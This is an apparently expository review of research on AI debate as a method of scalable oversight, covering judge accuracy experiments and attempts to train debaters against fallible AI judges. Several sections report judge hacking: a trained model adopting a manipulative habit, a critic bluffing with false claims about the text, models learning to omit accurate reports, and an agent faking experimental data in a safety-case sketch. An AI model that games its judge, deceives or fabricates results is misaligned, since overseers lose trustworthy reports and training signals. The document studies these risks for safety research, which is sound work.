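For their own test, presented in July 2026, Jiang and colleagues used three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, SuperGPQA covers 285 disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam covers more than 100 subjects. They used two pairs of strong models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The models in each pair answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two was right. The judges were small models,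 GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the alternative, which the researchers call *disagreement resolution*, the two models look for the specific point that causes their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer.

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
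| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| A disagreement-resolution discussion | 62.1% |

Debate more than doubled the judge's accuracy by cutting a long list of options down to two. On each question, exactly one of the two models was right, so a judge who picked between their answers at random would have been right half the time. On average, the arguments did not help these judges choose between the two. Judges did better when the models never replied to each other.

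The judge contributed little to the accuracy of disagreement resolution, the winning method. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The method's accuracy was therefore almost exactly the rate at which the models agreed on the correct answer. A judge who always sided with the stronger model of each pair would have averaged 64.6%, slightly better than disagreement resolution. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 persuaded each other of the wrong answer so often that the judges scored below 40%.

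Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and they accept that a dishonest model would defeat their method as easily as it would defeat debate. If two honest witnesses disagree about coin 15, letting them compare memories is a good idea. But a liar will refuse to change her answer, and the judge will be no better able to tell who is right than after a debate.

These questions also mix the two kinds of gap. A chemistry question in GPQA might involve a reaction the judge has never heard of, a calculation it can't follow, or both, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate them. The effect of judge ability suggests that reasoning matters. When the researchers ranked judges by how well they did alone, disagreement resolution was better than debate by 6.3 points for the weakest, but debate was better by about three points for the stronger ones.

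### What the judge knew beforehand

A judge with no source to consult can still rely on memory, which can make a method of supervision look better than it is. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with an AI model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without its help. The experiment didn't involve debate, but many researchers took the result as an encouraging sign for human supervision in general.

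In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This would be surprising if they were catching the model's mistakes by questioning it. A simpler explanation is that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

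Suppose there are a hundred questions with four options each. A person knows the answers to 40 and guesses at the rest, scoring about 55. The model scores 75, and is right equally often on the questions the person knows and the ones the person doesn't. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the team scores 40 + 45 = 85, which is more than either would score alone, without anyone checking an answer.

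Suppose a better model can also give all 40 of the person's answers. It scores 85 by itself, and the person adds nothing. The advantage came from facts the person had and the model lacked, whereas debate is meant to handle the reverse situation.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Few people could answer these questions from memory. In one experiment, 192 people with no access to outside sources each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time.

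| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation, a very short form of debate. This made no significant difference overall, though in an exploratory analysis it helped when the model was wrong. People who overcame a wrong answer often did so because the model had contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a capable deceiver, or on a model that is consistently mistaken.

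In the other experiment, participants could search the internet. For each of 48 questions, 106 participants read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about twenty minutes researching it. They finished more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 73% or 74%, depending on whether they had a list of AI-generated research questions. They would have scored 75% by always accepting GPT-4's answer, and ten people who searched the web without any AI answer scored 73%.

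Access to sources doesn't guarantee that a person can check a claim. They may find a page that supports part of the model's explanation and take it as support for the conclusion. In a debate, an opponent could point out the part that fails, but this experiment had no opponent. Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

### Contested and little-known facts

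In two recent studies, human judges assessed debates about public facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters, who had reference material and cited it.

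| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

These figures come from 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate helped both groups by about seven points, but they still misjudged three claims in ten. In consultancy, when judges began with the right answer and the consultant defended the wrong one, only about half of them kept their answer.

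Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Hearing from an opponent seems to have helped these judges keep right answers as well as correct wrong ones. The debaters' sources may also have helped, so the result doesn't show how well judges would do if debaters made claims without any sources.

Carro and colleagues came closer to that in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements on each. One pair concerned whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three short turns each, and each human judge read a single debate.

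Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no gain. The improvement is statistically significant, but the low starting point makes it look more impressive. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic, and the judges as a whole started well below the 50% expected from guessing. After the debate they were about eight points above it. When several judges' answers were combined by weighted voting, accuracy was higher, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

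The judges could work out some of the truth without a source because these facts are connected to other things people know. If supersonic airliners had never carried passengers, there would have been no tickets, no airline crews and no retired aircraft in museums, and many people remember something that contradicts this. Judges have no related knowledge that would contradict a lie about coin 15.

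The debaters may also have been easier to see through than a determined liar. Carro and colleagues had to instruct them to hold consistent positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise begin to agree with each other.

AI judges responded less predictably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Both already knew most of the answers, so the debates could correct few mistakes but could mislead them on many questions they would have answered correctly. A similar risk arose when copies of the same judge discussed a question as a group. A minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. In groups of different models, the pattern reversed.

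### Telling missing facts from weak reasoning

Most of these experiments weren't designed to separate the two problems, and some can't separate them. The table sorts the experiments by what the judge lacked.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Which problem it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues, physics puzzles | An understanding of the physics | Mostly weak reasoning, by choice of question |
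| Kenton and colleagues, hidden articles | A text that debaters could quote | Missing facts, with proof available |
| Kenton and colleagues, no hidden article | Knowledge or reasoning, depending on the task | Weak reasoning in logic and mathematics, a mixture elsewhere |
| Elasky and colleagues | The ability to check a visible solution | Weak reasoning |
| Jiang and colleagues | Specialist knowledge and the ability to use it | A mixture |
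| Recchia and colleagues | Specialist knowledge, with web access in one experiment | A mixture, without a full debate |
| Rahman and colleagues | Research findings, and sometimes an open mind | A mixture, with citations |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known public facts | Mostly missing facts, with help from general knowledge |

No row covers a skilled liar debating a fact that the judge can't check or infer from anything else. Researchers could test this case fairly easily. They could generate a few hundred private records at random, such as the contents of numbered boxes, show them to two debaters trained to win, and hold each debate twice, once with authenticated quotations and once without. Because the contents would be random, the judge couldn't infer them or recall them from prior knowledge.

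Khan and colleagues' comparison of quotations with bare arguments was a step in this direction, but their records were stories, in which a false claim has to fit the rest of the plot, and their debaters were reluctant to lie. If the argument about the closed room is right, then with random records and no quotations, even the best possible judge would do no better than one who ignored the debate and guessed from the known odds. If judges did do better, researchers should be able to find the reason in the transcripts, perhaps some habit of speech that gave the liars away. They could then test whether that habit persisted after more training.

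## What happens when debaters are trained against a fallible judge

Most of the AI debaters described so far were only instructed to argue a side and were not rewarded for winning. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and training is a harder test of debate. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training program makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is the judge's verdict, training strengthens whatever persuades the judge, including any false claim that the judge tends to accept without checking.

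Suppose a model has fifty possible answers to a question. Two of them are wrong, but rest on an invented fact that the judge finds more convincing than anything in the other 48. An answer drawn at random is one of those two 4% of the time. If the developer draws ten answers and keeps the judge's favourite, the chance of keeping one of the two rises to 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. With a hundred draws it is about 98%. Selecting answers by the judge's approval makes these errors more common, even though the judge is no worse than before.

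Researchers call it *judge hacking* when a debater in training gains reward from the judge's errors rather than from better answers. The judge may err because it skipped a check it could have made or because it had no way to check. Training experiments so far have dealt with skipped checks.

### Five experiments with checkable disputes

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on the hidden-story questions in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In 2026, Google DeepMind trained debaters on mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, as did a small project that published an update in July. The same year, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having a model write many answers and keeping those the judge liked best (best-of-n). In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou tried to train both players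 in prover-estimator debate, where Bob gives probabilities for Alice's sub-claims.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Method | How the judge could check a disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts | Learning from pairs of speeches, one of which the judge preferred | Verified quotations |
| Mathematics, July 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Reinforcement learning | Working through the solution |
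| Mathematics, Google DeepMind | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Reinforcement learning | Working through the solution |
| Programs, visual puzzles and formal proofs | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Weaker open-weight models | Best-of-n, with no training | Running the program, comparing the grids, or using a proof checker |
| Stories, prover-estimator debate | Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 | Reinforcement learning for Alice, practice at forecasting for Bob | Reading the story |

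In the first four experiments, the researchers used the correct answers to measure results but not to reward the debaters, except in comparison runs. In Guan and Hou's experiment, the rewards came from the two AI models that settled the final claims.

A judge could in principle check the disputed steps in every row, so none of these results extends to a fact like coin 15. They show how training affects claims that a judge could check but often doesn't.

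### Better answers and worse verdicts

During training, Arnesen and colleagues' debaters went from winning 31% of debates against other versions of themselves to winning 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

Rebuttals don't seem to explain the gain. Averaged over training, the judge was right in 77% of debates. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. One-round and two-round debates gave the same accuracy. The judge apparently benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both answers, which is possible only when there is evidence to show.

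The July project found that answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. With the weaker judge, solutions improved throughout training and were better than those of a model trained without a critic, though not as good as those of a model trained on the correct answers. In the longer of two debate formats, however, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to attack almost every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The stronger judge showed the same trend more gradually. These results come from a single set of runs with one random seed.

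The solutions could still improve because training compares several answers to the same question. If the judge accepts a correct solution 20% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, correct solutions receive more reward than average even though the judge rejects most of them. A judge who can't see coin 15 accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so training only pushes debaters towards the side the judge already favours.

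Google DeepMind's results are the most encouraging of the five. Its baseline was a single model, Alice, trained to satisfy the judge with no opponent. Alice's reward kept rising, but the accuracy of its solutions peaked and then fell.

One problem from late in the baseline training shows how the judge failed. A boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished before lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice counted the 128 sets of letters that could be left over from 1 to 7, and assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 already, or might type some older letters before it arrives. A set of *k* older letters therefore has *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total across all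 the sets is 704. The judge repeated Alice's reasoning and accepted 128, though it needed no outside facts to catch the mistake.

Adding a critic, Bob, kept the judge's verdicts much more reliable:

| What determined Alice's reward | Her best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, a gain of only two percentage points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability may be more useful than the gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

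The result depends on a word limit on Bob's visible critique. The researchers set it at between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run, but let him reason privately at length. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They acknowledge that a short limit may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

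### Whether training encourages invented claims

None of the five experiments reports how often debaters made false or unsupported claims at each stage of training, so the evidence is indirect. Arnesen and colleagues come closest by measuring quotations. By the end of training, their debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than at the start. Their consultants quoted 70% fewer, but this drop is barely significant because the consultants' figures varied so much.

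Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim is easier to notice beside a speech with better evidence. That seems plausible for the stories, where either debater can use verified quotations, but when neither side has evidence, the judge cannot make this comparison.

In Google DeepMind's baseline runs, Alice developed a manipulative habit unrelated to mathematics. It appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Alice trained against Bob, she did not show this behaviour late in training, though she still took shortcuts.

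However, Bob became less candid. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. Under some versions of his instructions he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and under others he was supposed to present the strongest case against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way under both, because he earned reward only when the judge rejected her solution.

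The clearest evidence that debaters make things up comes from runs with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had fewer than fifty words for its verdict. In these runs, Bob relied mainly on bluffs, including false statements about what Alice had said or what was in the question. The judge could have disproved those statements by rereading the text, but Bob easily swayed it. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what she achieved with the standard judge and no reply. But she also became more aggressive, so the improvement did not come from sound argument alone.

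Alice can answer a false account of her solution by pointing to what she wrote, which she couldn't do in a dispute about coin 15.

The researchers also tested debaters that were initially instructed to deceive. Alice, told to give wrong answers, gradually began solving the problems correctly instead, which the researchers suggest was the easier way to win. Bob, told to mislead the weakened judge, kept inventing errors despite training. Both results make sense if training rewards whatever persuades the judge. When a claim can't be verified, telling the truth is an easier way to win only if the truth sounds more likely.

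*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says that debate can work as intended even if Bob lies. It compares him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, the method keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate.

This is reasonable if Alice can make a correct solution clear enough to survive false criticism. But suppose she truthfully reports that an overnight test failed, Bob says it passed, and the judge believes him. Alice then loses reward for an accurate report. After enough such cases, she may learn to leave these reports out or say what the judge expects, and the developer would keep those answers.

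Even a critic rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict may find it hard to persuade. In a separate test, Google DeepMind used the correct answers as a training signal for Bob. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway. Bob had this difficulty even in mathematics, where he could in principle show every step.

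### Whether the critic needs training too

Arcadia Alignment had its debater write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker model scored the exchanges, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each player could submit the best of ten attempts. The debater alone cost about $500 a question, so they could afford only 28 questions in the main experiment.

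On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge liked best raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this overfitting to the judge, and adding a rebuttal raised her accuracy further. On visual puzzles, choosing the solution the judge liked best improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critique, and a rebuttal improved it further. On formal proofs, the critique helped but the rebuttal lowered accuracy.

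The extra rounds also give the players more text to work with, so the researchers tried giving Alice a similar amount of extra reasoning instead. Debate was still better on programs and puzzles, but extra reasoning was better on formal proofs.

Using Bob's best critique out of ten instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on both players becoming strong. Google DeepMind, by contrast, concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice, because in its preliminary runs, training her against a critic who never changed worked no better than training her without one.

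The difference may lie in the methods. Reinforcement learning can teach Alice habits that work on every question, and a fixed critic may not be able to handle those habits. Best-of-n can't teach them because it only selects among answers to one question. When Google DeepMind cut its training set to a fifth of its size, Alice's skill at persuading the judge still carried over to new problems better than her mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest that a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on many questions, while mathematical methods are more specific to particular problems. If so, a debater who learns to win with an unverifiable assertion on one subject may start making such assertions on others, though nobody has tested this.

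### When the training barely changed the debaters

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect standard training methods to work for prover-estimator debate if arguments are stable and the debaters claim only things they can establish. They also argue that a developer could use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training had succeeded, because it would fall below a known threshold if she couldn't make suitable arguments.

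Guan and Hou found little sign of this learning. They updated Bob after every batch of debates to make his probabilities match the final judge's answers, and updated Alice after every fifth batch. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and his probabilities did not improve steadily. Alice's average reward was usually below zero, and her behaviour hardly changed. Runs with larger models, including one that took four days, also produced no clear learning.

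A sample transcript helps explain why. Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 50% even though he could read the whole story. The final judge's answers were also noisy, so both players had little to learn from.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and how language models learn. They say that debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies. But the prover's behaviour barely changed and it mostly lost reward, which is hard to reconcile with exploitation. The models may have been too small to break down a question, which seems an equally good explanation. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the protocol, and they did not test it on obfuscated arguments.

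Lechner and colleagues argue that having debaters compete can itself be worse for learning than having them cooperate. Cooperation might help in a setting like this one, where the judge can check the story, but for uncheckable facts it would encourage the matching lies that Irving and colleagues warned about.

Even if training succeeded, Alice's payoff would be a limited measure of that success, because it depends on the judge's answers and not directly on the facts.

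### The requirement for good human input

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues requires good human input, debaters that don't hold back good strategies during training, and a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. They say the safety argument isn't strong with current techniques.

In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments, neither debater improved consistently after about 40% of training, which suggests that they had settled into stable strategies. But the separate test with correct answers showed that Bob could learn to identify wrong solutions when rewarded for it. Debaters with stable strategies may therefore still not be using all of their ability.

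The experiments offer much less evidence of good human input, because all five used AI judges. Buhl and colleagues also expect AI models to stand in for people during training. The developer would then have to show that people's judgements are accurate enough and that the models reproduce them closely enough. Both are needed because even a model that imitated people perfectly could be wrong about facts they can't check.

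Carro and colleagues found that prompted debates improved people's judgements more reliably than they improved the judgements of weaker AI models. They doubt that fully automated training is safe when the stakes are high. Evidence about what helps human judges is still limited. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people who based their verdicts on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, but the sample was small.

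Buhl and colleagues distinguish random errors, which should cancel out over many training debates, from systematic ones, which won't. Google DeepMind's method reduces random errors by asking the judge for eight separate verdicts and averaging them. Averaging doesn't help when the judge lacks a fact, because the judge reaches all eight verdicts without it. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, adding more AI judges to a panel did not significantly improve its accuracy, even though different judges might make different mistakes.

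Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring systematic error by comparing human verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics. They acknowledge that the results might not carry over to questions without known answers. The results almost certainly wouldn't carry over to cases where the judge lacks facts, because a mathematics problem usually contains everything the judge needs to know.

They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. But a block, like a draw or a plea of ignorance, would also appeal to a debater who expects to lose. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, which gives some reason for caution.

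One danger in the sketch is that the agent fakes experimental data. To guard against this, the developer has another version of the model check the finished paper in several debates, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If a judge wrongly accepts a faked result 20% of the time, independently in each debate, five debates reduce the risk to about 0.03%. But if the judge accepts it because nobody outside the data centre can tell whether the experiment took place, all five debates are likely to have the same result, and the risk stays close to 20%.

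The developer also resets the data centre after every run so that the agent can't carry a plan into the next one. The reset may erase the only records that could show whether the data were real, unless the developer first saves logs that the agent couldn't have altered.
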